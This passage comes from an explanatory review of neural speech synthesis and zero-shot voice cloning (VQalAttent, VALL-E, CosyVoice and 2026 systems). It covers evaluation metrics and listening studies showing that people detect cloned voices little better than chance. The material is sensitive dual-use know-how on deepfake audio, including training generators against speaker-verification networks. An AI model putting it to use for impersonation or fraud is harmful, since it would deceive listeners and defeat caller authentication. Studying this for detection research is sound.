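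Raising the temperature makes the output more varied but also more prone to mistakes. Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic report no temperature for VQalAttent, although the setting could affect both qualities they measured.

### Why rounding makes prediction easier

VQalAttent works with mel spectrograms of 5,632 values each. A model that predicted those values directly, one after another, would need some way to represent uncertainty about a real number. If a point in the spectrogram is loud in half of the plausible pronunciations and silent in the other half, the best single guess is medium loudness. The same kind of averaging made older synthesisers sound muffled. Predicting a bell curve instead of a single number doesn't help much, since the curve would still peak in the middle.

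With tokens, the model can give a 50% probability to an entry that stands for a loud patch, 50% to one that stands for a silent patch, and nothing to those in between. *WaveNet* (2016) gives this as a reason for predicting audio samples as categories, even though sound pressure is continuous, because a list of probabilities makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. There can't be too many categories, so WaveNet reduced the number of possible values for each audio sample from the usual 65,536 to 256.

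WaveNet rounded each sample separately, whereas a learned codebook rounds a group of values together, which also shortens the sequence. The more compressed version of VQalAttent uses one token for each patch of 16 spectrogram values. The transformer therefore predicts 352 tokens instead of 5,632 values, which cuts the computation for self-attention by a factor of 16², or 256. The decoder fills in the fine detail of each patch, so the transformer doesn't have to model it.

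*Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* describes a 2025 system that avoids rounding. It predicts continuous values using a mixture of three bell curves, so the combined distribution can have several peaks. The system rebuilt speech more accurately than EnCodec, and its lead grew when a language model had to predict the codes first. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (Yang, 2026) discusses two newer continuous systems, DiTAR and CALM, in which an autoregressive model keeps track of what has come before and a second generator adds the acoustic detail at each step. Yang argues that this division matters more than whether the values are discrete.

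### From recordings to four digit generators

The recordings come from AudioMNIST, a public collection of spoken digits that Becker, Ackermann and colleagues presented in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (2018). Sixty people said each digit from 0 to 9 fifty times in quiet offices, producing 30,000 clips, or about 9.5 hours of audio. Only 12 of the speakers were women.

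Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic trimmed the silence from each clip and stretched or squeezed the rest to a fixed duration. This makes the task much simpler because the transformer never has to predict when a word ends, but it also removes natural differences in length. They then converted each clip to a mel spectrogram with 64 frequency bands and 88 time frames, which gives the 5,632 values, and rescaled these to a common range.

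Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic trained two VQ-VAE tokenisers, each with a codebook of 256 entries and a loss much like the one in the previous section. The "long" tokeniser reduces a spectrogram to a grid of 32 by 44 tokens, or 1,408 tokens. They chose this size because it took 1,480 numbers per spectrogram to capture 99% of the variation in the training data with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The "short" tokeniser halves each side of the grid to 16 by 22, or 352 tokens. At 8 bits per token, a spoken digit takes 11,264 bits in the long version and 2,816 bits in the short one.

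A program flattens the grid into a single sequence, and a transformer learns to predict it. Unlike with a single-codebook codec, the previous token in the sequence may not represent the previous moment in the sound, because the grid has a frequency axis as well as a time axis.

A transformer trained only on these sequences produces whichever digit the sampling happens to lead to. To choose the digit, Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic trained further versions with an extra token, the class token, which labels the digit in each recording. It comes first, so every later prediction can take it into account:

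p(c₁, …, cₙ | digit) = p(c₁ | digit) · p(c₂ | digit, c₁) · …

In training, the sequences that follow the token for "seven" all come from recordings of "seven". To generate a seven, a program supplies that class token and samples the rest. *When Worse is Better* (Ramanujan, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to select the subject of a generated image. The versions without a class token ("unconditioned") start from a marker that carries no information about the digit.

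Two lengths, each with and without the class token, give four generators. Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic sampled 5,000 fakes for each comparison, and the generators with the class token produced 500 of each digit.

### Measuring fidelity and diversity

A generator can fail in two different ways. It may produce sounds that no person would make, or it may produce good sounds but always the same few. Researchers therefore use separate measures for realism and variety:

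fidelity = generated samples that lie among the real ones / all generated samples

diversity = real samples that lie among the generated ones / all real samples

A generator that repeated one perfect "seven" would have a fidelity of 1 and a diversity close to 0.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as lying "among" the other samples. VQalAttent's scores use a method introduced in *TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023). The method places a small bump at each real sample's position, adds the bumps together, and keeps the region where the total exceeds a threshold. It estimates the threshold by repeatedly resampling the data, so that a few stray samples don't enlarge the region. It does the same for the generated samples, and it leaves strays out of the counts for both real and generated samples.

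The scores were as follows. (An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last column is the share of fakes that a separate classifier assigned to the intended digit, which only makes sense if there was an intended digit.)

| Version | Tokens | Epochs | Fidelity | Diversity | Digit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unconditioned | 1,408 | 70 | 0.51 | 1.0 | – |
| Long, conditioned | 1,408 | 70 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 91.2% |
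| Short, unconditioned | 352 | 50 | 0.57 | 1.0 | – |
| Short, conditioned | 352 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 90.9% |

Roughly nine in ten fakes from the best version resembled real recordings by this measure, compared with about half from the other three. Diversity was almost perfect for all four versions, partly because the researchers requested equal numbers of every digit from the conditioned ones. They couldn't specify digits for the unconditioned versions, but they still heard all ten in the output, in various male and female voices.

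High diversity with a fidelity of about 0.5 is somewhat suspicious, though. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that an earlier diversity measure can reward generators for bad output. If the fakes are unrealistic but widely scattered, the region around them becomes so large that it includes most real samples. Kim and colleagues designed TopP&R to resist such errors, but it has had less outside scrutiny than competing measures. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran a series of simple tests on the common fidelity and diversity measures, and every measure failed many of them. They left out TopP&R because it was too slow. It hadn't finished comparing 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points in two dimensions after 30 minutes.

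Neither score would reveal a generator that had merely memorised its training recordings, since copies of real speech are both realistic and varied.

The classifier identified every real test recording correctly. Its accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on the conditioned fakes, and roughly the same for the long and short versions, even though their fidelity was 0.45 and 0.90 respectively. A fake can evidently be recognisable as a "seven" without being a typical one. *VQalAttent* reports that the classifier recognised 96.6% of real digits after they had passed through the long tokeniser and back, and 96.1% for the short one. The tokeniser therefore accounts for nearly four of the nine or so points lost on the fakes, and the transformer accounts for the rest.

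### Why better reconstruction did not give better samples

The long tokeniser keeps four times as many tokens and rebuilds real digits slightly better, yet the fakes made with it were less realistic. The most likely reason is that its sequences are harder to predict. The transformer makes 1,408 choices in a row, and each one depends on all the earlier ones. For illustration, if every choice had a 0.1% chance of spoiling the result, a sequence of 352 tokens would come out intact 70% of the time, and one of 1,408 tokens only 24% of the time.

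Training time confounds this comparison. Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic first trained all the transformers for 50 epochs, and the fidelity of the long versions was close to zero. Another 20 epochs raised it to 0.51 and 0.45. Scores that rise so fast have probably not reached their limit, and the researchers attribute the low scores to insufficient training. (They mention only 50 epochs when they report the classifier's results, so the 91.2% for the long version may belong to the model whose fidelity was near zero.) The experiment therefore shows that short sequences are easier to learn with limited training, but not which version would be better after full training.

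The effect of the class token is also unclear. Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic suggest that it helps by making the sequences less uncertain. Fidelity rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in the short versions, which fits that explanation, but fell from 0.51 to 0.45 in the long ones. Each version has only one score, so there is no way to tell whether the fall is due to chance.

Experiments with larger models support the idea that the best tokeniser depends on the generator. Ramanujan and colleagues trained image generators of several sizes and found that, for a given amount of computation, small ones did better with fewer tokens per image, while large ones could benefit from more. With little training, a codebook of about 1,000 entries gave better images than one of 131,000, although it rebuilt real images less accurately. With a thousand times as much training, the larger codebook gave better images. VQalAttent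 is at the small end of this range, where one would expect the short sequences to work better.

The fine acoustic detail in codec tokens makes speech even harder to predict. *LLM-Codec* (Chung, Chen and Lee, 2026) gives the example of one person saying "hello" twice. The pitch and breath differ slightly, so the codec might produce the tokens 1042, 3891, 2847, 1923 the first time and 1042, 3892, 2851, 1919 the second. A language model has to treat these as different sequences, although the word and the speaker are the same.

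Chung and colleagues retrained an existing codec so that its tokens would also be easy for a language model to predict. They then tested whether a model trained on the tokens gave a higher probability to a normal recording than to an altered one, such as one in which the speaker changed halfway through. It did so 61.6% of the time. With ordinary codecs, the figure was 48 to 50%, no better than guessing, however well the codec reconstructed sound. The comparison somewhat favours the new codec, because its language model started with token vectors that were already trained. But *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) reports a similar result: training a codec with prediction in mind improved speech recognition and text-to-speech, while its reconstruction quality stayed about the same.

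### From generated tokens to audible speech

The weakest step in VQalAttent is the last one, which turns the decoder's mel spectrogram into a waveform. The spectrogram has no phases, and the conversion added enough noise to make some of the digits unintelligible. Rodriguez and Kokalj-Filipovic suspect that these bad examples also lowered the fidelity scores, but this seems doubtful because they describe comparing token sequences, which are generated before any sound. The classifier worked on spectrograms, so the noise didn't affect it either. Its 91% therefore probably overstates how many digits a listener would understand, and there was no listening panel to check. The researchers argue that a vocoder or a reversible transform would solve the problem.

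Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2026), in *Discrete-Space Generative AI Pipeline for Semantic Transmission of Signals*, took the second route and replaced the mel spectrogram with one that keeps the phases, again using 352 tokens per digit. They also tried giving the transformer the first part of a real token sequence to complete. When the transformer received at least half of the tokens, a classifier always recognised the digit. To their surprise, the transformer needed the fewest real tokens with the largest codebook, although a larger codebook gives it more options to choose from. Model size may explain this, since the transformer they list for 1,024 codebook entries is about 60 times as large as the one for 128.

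VQalAttent is still far from producing a convincing deepfake. It can generate only ten words, and the user can choose the digit but not the voice, which depends on the sampling. Nobody tested its output against a spoofing detector, and its fidelity of 0.90 doesn't predict how such a test would go. Fidelity measures whether a fake falls in the same broad region as real recordings, whereas a detector can pick up small traces that nearly all the fakes share. Larger voice-cloning systems also predict tokens, but they replace the class token with text and a short recording of the person to imitate.

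## Cloning a particular voice from a short recording

VALL-E, a research system from Microsoft, can read a written sentence aloud in a person's voice, given three seconds of that person's speech. Researchers call this zero-shot voice cloning because the system needs no retraining and the person need not appear in its training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents VALL-E as the first text-to-speech system to use codec tokens in place of the mel spectrogram. Newer systems outperform VALL-E, but most still share part of its design.

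### One sentence through VALL-E

The user supplies the recording, its transcript and the new sentence. A program converts both texts into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and joins them into one sequence. EnCodec, set to eight layers, turns the three-second recording into 225 frames of eight tokens each, and these tokens are the prompt.

A transformer then predicts the first layer of the new speech. Its input is the phonemes followed by the prompt's 225 first-layer tokens. Like VQalAttent, it adds one token at a time, stopping when it samples an end token. A two-second sentence takes about 150 steps. Generating tokens in order means the length doesn't have to be set in advance, which helps because people speak at very different speeds.

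A second transformer fills in layers two to eight. For each layer it reads the phonemes, the whole prompt and the layers of new speech that already exist. It predicts all 150 tokens of the layer at once and always takes the most probable ones. This needs seven passes, whereas going token by token would need 1,050. If x stands for the phonemes, P for the prompt, P₁ for its first layer and Cⱼ for layer j of the new speech, the whole calculation is

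p(C | x, P) = p(C₁ | x, P₁) · p(C₂ | x, P, C₁) · … · p(C₈ | x, P, C₁, …, C₇)

Finally, EnCodec's decoder turns the 1,200 new tokens into a waveform. The model samples the first layer of tokens, so the result varies from run to run. When Wang and colleagues generated "I must do something about it" twice, only the second version stressed "must".

### Why the prompt carries over more than the voice

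VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, while earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. The audiobooks had no transcripts, so a speech recogniser produced transcripts that contained some errors.

The first transformer learned to predict every token from the ones before it, so the start of each training clip served as a prompt for the rest, though nobody had marked it as one. Within a clip of 10 to 20 seconds, the speaker, the mood and the room rarely change, so a model that continues them makes better predictions. Given three seconds of an angry voice in an echoing room, it will tend to continue with the same voice, anger and echo. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E reproduced echo and emotion from its prompts, but they supported this with sample recordings rather than measurements.

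The generated speech takes its words mostly from the text and its voice mostly from the prompt. Removing the prompt from the first transformer lowered speaker similarity from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second transformer still received it, and the word error rate did not change. In a separate test of the second transformer, adding the phonemes cut the word error rate from 19.6% to 3.0%, and adding the prompt then raised speaker similarity from 0.541 to 0.732.

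### How researchers score a clone

To check the words, researchers run a speech recogniser on the clone and compare its transcript with the intended text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the intended text

For Chinese they usually count characters instead. On short audiobook clips from LibriSpeech, a standard test collection, VALL-E compared as follows with real speech and with YourTTS, the best earlier system:

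| | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.2% | 0.754 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 |

The score includes the recogniser's mistakes, so even real speech scores above 0%. With a different recogniser, the real clips in this test scored 1.6%. Similarity scores likewise depend on the network that computes the embeddings, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if the set-up was the same.

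Listening tests are even harder to compare. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes the three common kinds. For a mean opinion score (MOS), listeners rate single clips from 1 to 5. For a comparative score (CMOS), they hear two clips and rate one against the other from −3 to +3. For a similarity score (SMOS), they rate the similarity of two voices from 1 to 5.

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, so a system's mean opinion score (MOS) depends on the other systems in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took an old test of 187 systems and had new listeners rate only the best of them. When only the top 11 were included, five of which were real speech, one synthesiser scored 1.28 points lower than before, although its recordings hadn't changed.

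Cooper and Yamagishi also point out that the reported mean opinion score (MOS) of Tacotron 2, the system that popularised WaveNet as a vocoder, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and versions of the system differed too, so one can't say how much of the drop came from comparison with better systems. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise researchers to include rival systems in their own listening test instead of quoting published scores. They add that papers shouldn't call a score predicted by a program a MOS, because it isn't a person's opinion.

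### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

VALL-E sometimes got stuck. A common remedy for erratic sampling is to draw only from the most probable tokens, but the model may then choose the silence token repeatedly and never finish. In *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the program first draws from the most probable tokens. If the chosen token is already too common among the last ten, the program draws again from all the tokens. VALL-E 2 can also predict first-layer tokens in pairs, which halves the number of steps with little loss of quality.

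The new sampling method cut the word error rate on LibriSpeech to 1.5%, from 3.1% for a version of VALL-E trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues claimed that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity", meaning that it scored at least as well as real recordings for correct words, naturalness and similarity. They stated that the claim rested only on LibriSpeech and VCTK, a collection of short sentences read by people with various English accents. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Does Current Deepfake Audio Detection Model Effectively Detect ALM-based Deepfake Audio?*, repeat the claim without that qualification.

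The evidence for parity is thin, even on those two collections. In a test of 40 sentences, listeners preferred VALL-E 2 to real LibriSpeech recordings by 0.033 points on the seven-point comparative scale. They rated its similarity to the prompt at 4.61, against 4.13 for another real recording of the same person. The clone probably scored higher because it copies the manner of the prompt, while a real speaker may read the next sentence differently.

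Real speech scored higher than the clones on other measures. The automatic similarity score was 0.643 for VALL-E 2 and 0.779 for real speech. Passing real speech through EnCodec lowered its score to 0.715, so the codec may explain nearly half of the gap. On VCTK with ten-second prompts, listeners rated the clones 3.95 for similarity and real speech 4.74. The version that predicts tokens in pairs scored 4.26.

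Claims that synthetic speech matches human speech are older than VALL-E 2. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) claimed "human-level quality" for a model trained on a single voice because listeners showed no significant preference for real recordings. Cooper and colleagues warn that such a result may only mean the test was too weak to detect a difference.

In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners directly whether each voice was a human or a machine. F5-TTS, an open system that had outscored real speech in a comparative test, passed for human in 47% of trials across three collections, compared with 74% for real recordings. This result weakens the usual evidence for parity with human speech, but it doesn't settle the case of VALL-E 2, which Microsoft had no plans to release and which Varadhan and colleagues didn't test.

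### Starting from a text model

VALL-E's transformers were trained only on speech and its transcripts. Many later systems start from a language model already trained on text. Llasa, for example, adds 65,536 tokens that represent sounds to Meta's Llama models, in sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. According to its model card, *LLaSA* (2025), it was trained on 250,000 hours of Chinese and English speech.

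Llasa needs no second transformer because its codec has a single codebook. The *Llasa* project page reports that more training computation consistently improved the model's understanding of the text and its ability to follow a prompt. Another such system, *Spark-TTS* (2025), also uses a single stream of tokens, but with separate kinds for the content and for the speaker's characteristics.

Starting from a text model helps with ambiguous spellings such as "polish", because the model has already learned how words are used. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from a small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and no longer needed a separate network to process the text. It also dropped the conversion to phonemes, so the model learns pronunciation directly from written text.

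### Hybrids: tokens for content, a flow model for detail

In Alibaba's CosyVoice series, by contrast, a language model generates tokens that mainly describe what to say, and another model adds the fine detail of the voice. *CosyVoice* (2024) presents the original system, which was trained on more than 170,000 hours of speech, 130,000 of them Chinese, according to *Enabling Beam Search for Language Model-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024).

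In CosyVoice 2, the tokens come from a speech recogniser with a rounding step in the middle, trained to transcribe speech from the rounded values. The tokens therefore keep what helps to identify words, but the training doesn't require them to keep enough detail to rebuild the sound. There are only 25 per second, compared with EnCodec's 600. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) adds other training tasks, such as recognising the emotion and the language, so that the tokens carry more than the words.

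To turn the tokens into a mel spectrogram, CosyVoice 2 uses flow matching, a method that gradually transforms random noise into data. During training, a program mixes a real spectrogram X₁ with noise X₀:

Xₜ = (1 − t) · X₀ + t · X₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to speech at a constant velocity of X₁ − X₀. If one value in the noise is −0.4 and the corresponding value in the speech is 1.6, the velocity is 2.0, and the mixture's value at t = 0.5 is 0.6. A network learns to estimate the velocity from the mixture, the tokens, a voice embedding and part of the real spectrogram. To generate speech, the program starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, using the network's estimated velocity at each one. A vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into a waveform.

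*Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) explains that this process uses the prompt twice. The language model continues the prompt's tokens, which carries over accent, rhythm and emotion. The flow model then takes the prompt's spectrogram as the beginning and generates the rest to match, which carries over the timbre, or tone colour, of the voice. CosyVoice 2 generates speech from tokens, but its last stage is a vocoder rather than a codec's decoder, so its output is not strictly codec-generated speech.

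CosyVoice 2 can also start playing a sentence before it has finished generating it. The delay before the first sound is

delay = M · (time per token in the language model + in the flow model + in the vocoder)

where M is the number of tokens in the first batch. Du and colleagues set M to 15, or 0.6 seconds of speech. If the three stages took 5, 3 and 1 milliseconds per token, for example, the delay would be 15 × 9 = 135 milliseconds, short enough for a conversation.

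Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) halved the rate to 12.5 tokens per second in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, the newest system in this line. Such sparse tokens can't hold much detail, so the flow model takes the language model's internal values as input rather than the tokens alone. They also trained the flow model to produce clean speech from prompts with echo, background noise or telephone distortion. A poor recording of the target is therefore less of an obstacle than it was with VALL-E, which would have copied the echo.

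### Generators that do without discrete tokens

Several leading systems of 2026 have given up discrete tokens and, like DiTAR, predict continuous vectors. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tenlai-TTS 2.0*, explain the attraction in terms of information. A token from Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS is one of 59,049 possibilities, or about 16 bits, which gives roughly 200 bits per second. Tenlai-TTS 2.0 produces 25 vectors of 384 numbers per second. Unrounded numbers could in principle hold unlimited information, so its developers add random noise to cap the amount:

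bits per vector ≤ (384 / 2) · log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

Here σ is the strength of the noise relative to the signal. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 446 bits per vector, or 11,100 bits per second. Reducing the noise made it easier to rebuild real speech accurately but harder for the language model to predict the vectors, and the synthetic speech got worse. The digit generators had much the same trade-off between reconstruction and prediction.

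When a model picks a token, rounding turns a slightly wrong prediction into a valid codebook entry. These systems don't round, so a slightly wrong vector stays wrong and becomes part of the input for the next step. Errors can therefore build up over a long passage.

Other systems don't generate speech in order. F5-TTS uses flow matching to fill in the whole mel spectrogram together, after the program or the user sets its length. *WavTTS* (2026) and *BareWave* (2026) describe systems that generate the raw waveform without tokens or a spectrogram. All of these systems can also clone voices, but the account of token prediction in this and the previous sections doesn't apply to them.

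### The leading systems in 2026

Most developers now report results on Seed-TTS-Eval, a public test of zero-shot cloning in English and Chinese. The English part has 1,088 samples, and each system gets a prompt of about three seconds, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026). The scores below come from *FireRedTTS3* (2026), except those for Tenlai-TTS 2.0, which Gao and colleagues report:

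| System | What the main model generates | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS | discrete tokens, then continuous detail | 2.25% | 0.762 |
| CosyVoice 3 | discrete tokens, then continuous detail | 2.22% | 0.720 |
| F5-TTS | whole mel spectrogram | 2.00% | 0.670 |
| dots.tts | continuous vectors | 1.80% | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-TTS | discrete tokens | 1.23% | 0.717 |
| Tenlai-TTS 2.0 | continuous vectors | 1.08% | 0.766 |

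MiniMax-Speech, a commercial system, scored 1.65% and 0.692. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) gives FireRedTTS3 the highest English similarity in its comparison, at 0.772.

*FireRedTTS3* attributes its close match to avoiding rounding. The table only partly supports this, because Seed-TTS reaches 0.762 with tokens and F5-TTS reaches only 0.670 without them. Similarity also depends on how a system uses the prompt. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) compares continuing the prompt, as VALL-E does, with supplying it as a separate reference. Continuing the prompt gave higher similarity on all three parts of the test, and combining the two methods gave the highest.

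Developers have also begun to train models on the similarity and intelligibility scores used to evaluate them. Xiang and colleagues reward their flow model when a speaker verification network rates the output as similar to the target, and when a speech recogniser transcribes it correctly. Such training can raise the scores more than it improves what listeners hear. It also trains the generator against the kind of network that banks use to verify callers.

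Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS supports 16 languages and can generate up to three minutes of speech at a time. In July 2026 it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where people choose between two clips without knowing which system made them, although its margin of error overlapped with that of a rival, Simba 3.2. The leaderboard compares companies' stock voices, so it measures how pleasing the speech is and provides little evidence of how well a system clones a voice.

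### Typical faults

King considers current systems more natural than older ones but less predictable and less stable. Many of the faults come from generating speech in order. Nothing forces a model like VALL-E to go through the text exactly once, so it may skip or repeat a word. In a test by Varadhan and colleagues, 15 listeners noted skipped or repeated words in 7.6% of judgements of open systems, compared with 0.7% for real speech and 0.4% for commercial systems. This fault is therefore no longer a reliable sign of a fake.

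Failure to stop has a similar cause, since speech ends only when the model predicts an end. Xiang and colleagues penalise outputs of unusual length during training. F5-TTS avoids the problem by fixing the length of the speech beforehand, but a badly chosen length can make the speech unnaturally fast or slow.

Models still make more errors on difficult text. At one stage of its training, Tenlai-TTS 2.0 had a character error rate of 0.74% on the ordinary Chinese test and 7.08% on the hard one. A longer prompt can also increase errors, even as it makes the voice more similar. When Chen and colleagues lengthened VALL-E 2's prompt on VCTK from three seconds to ten, similarity rose from 0.447 to 0.558, but the word error rate rose from 0.9% to 3.3%. They suspect that the transformer has more difficulty keeping its place in a long sequence.

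The voice may drift over a long passage, because the model's own output makes up more and more of its input, leaving the original prompt a smaller share. Xiang and colleagues note that tests on short, clean sentences can hide such failures.

Voice cloning models reproduce accents less well when their training data has too few of them. Listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the speaker at 4.38 on LibriSpeech, close to the 4.50 for real speech. On VCTK, which has more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real speech 4.29. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their training data, 60,000 hours of audiobooks that still didn't cover everyone's voice. If a person's accent is rare in the data, the clone may have roughly the right timbre but a more standard pronunciation. People who know the speaker might notice this sooner than a program that compares embeddings.

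## Effects on listeners, voice authentication and fraud

Similarity scores measure how closely a clone matches its target, but a fraudster has to convince a particular person or machine. In several recent listening tests, people did only slightly better than chance at recognising good clones. Speaker verification systems also do badly unless they are paired with a spoofing detector.

### Listening tests with cloned voices

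Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, to clone 220 American speakers from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips had different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for:

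- 100% of pairs that came from one real person
- 83.3% of pairs that combined a real person with their clone
- 11.1% of pairs that came from two real people with similar voices

A clone passes for its target far more often than a similar-sounding human does, but less consistently than the target's real voice. While 58.6% of listeners recognised every genuine pair as the same person, only 26.6% said "same person" for every pair with a clone.

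Another 300 listeners had the harder task of hearing one clip at a time and judging whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

Psychologists describe such results with two rates. The hit rate is the share of real voices that listeners call real, here 67.4%. The false-alarm rate is the share of fakes that they call real, here 39.2%. A trusting listener will have high values for both and a suspicious one low values, so neither rate alone shows how well someone can tell the two apart. The usual measure of that is d′ ("d-prime"):

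d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For these listeners, d′ is 0.451 − (−0.274), or about 0.73. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The study used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from the VCTK collection, with about four minutes of speech from each. Fifty listeners in the UK called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Another 50 listeners, who also heard generic ElevenLabs voices that imitate no specific person, called 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones human. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused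 the recordings and clones with 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could play each clip only once. They gave the right answer 53.95% of the time.

The largest listening test is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players heard real recordings and fakes from 138 old and new synthesis systems, and made 35,532 judgements.

| Test | Listeners | Fakes | Real voices called real | Fakes called real | d′ |
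|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic voices | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 72% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | the same clones | 56.5% | 48.6% | 0.20 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 |

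(The d′ values follow from the average rates in each row. Lavan and colleagues instead averaged d′ over individual listeners, which gave 0.10 and 0.13.)

The first four rows all involve clones from the same company, so the differences between them must come largely from the clips and the set-up. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip, real or cloned, and regenerated clones that had audible faults. They reasoned that a deceiver would also pick the best output. Barrington and colleagues left in more of the imperfections of ordinary speech. Every listener correctly classified the same six recordings, which were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". A deceiver can discard bad takes when preparing a voice message, but has less opportunity to do so on a live call.

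Whether listeners judge a real recording to be human also depends on the other voices in the test, as mean opinion scores do. In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the only fakes were generic voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the only fakes were clones. Convincing fakes apparently make people more likely to doubt real voices.

### Newer generators and distrust of real speech

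Müller and Choong sorted their fakes by the type of system that made them. Players caught 76.8% of fakes from flow-matching models and 75.4% from older text-to-speech models, but only 65.9% from language models that predict codec tokens and 61.3% from commercial services. An automatic detector that ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time overall, but did worst on the token models, at 83.7%.

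This fits the idea that token-based speech is unusually hard to detect, but it isn't a clean test. Müller and Choong count the CosyVoice systems as flow-matching models, although they generate tokens first. Commercial services rarely publish their designs, so some may also use tokens.

The game also repeats one from 2021, in which players correctly identified 72.7% of real clips and 72.9% of fakes. By 2026 they did almost as well on fakes (71.2%) but worse on real clips (64.1%). Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of everything.

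I̶t̶ seems more likely that both things happened.

If the 2026 players had only grown more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as calling more real clips fake, but they did not catch more fakes. They were also worse at telling the two apart, with d′ calculated from the averages falling from 1.21 to 0.92. Two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 are newer than the first game, which may also explain part of the drop.

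Even a d′ of 0.92 is of little use when most calls are genuine. If ten calls in a thousand are fake, a listener with the 2026 error rates would suspect about seven of them, along with about 355 of the 990 genuine ones.

### Training, attention and confidence

Short training doesn't seem to help listeners detect deepfakes much better. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers on clones from GPT-SoVITS, an open-source system. Between two tests, the listeners heard 12 minutes of speech labelled as human or AI. Their sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. They also became more inclined to answer "AI", perhaps because two thirds of the training clips were synthetic. Their brain activity differed between human and synthetic speech after the training but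 not before it, so the brain may register differences that listeners can't yet use.

Feedback after every answer may work a little better. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67.0% in a player's first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. It levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of that gain may come from weaker players quitting.

Longer and more spontaneous speech is easier to judge. In a follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up had only 30 listeners, so it can't show whether length or spontaneity helped. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

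Listeners in these tests know that some of the voices may be fake, whereas people answering the phone usually aren't listening for fakes. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a light memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and they did better when related news footage accompanied the voice. This is mildly reassuring about distraction, but these participants also knew to listen for fakes.

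Listeners' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Ivory and colleagues calculated how well each listener's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. They also found that people who paid more attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, which is odd because Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from these clips. The link may be a coincidence, since the analysis included eight possible cues.

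### Voices that the listener knows

Most of these listeners had never heard the speakers before. A fraudster who imitates a relative or colleague is trying to fool someone who knows the voice well, and there is little evidence on such listeners.

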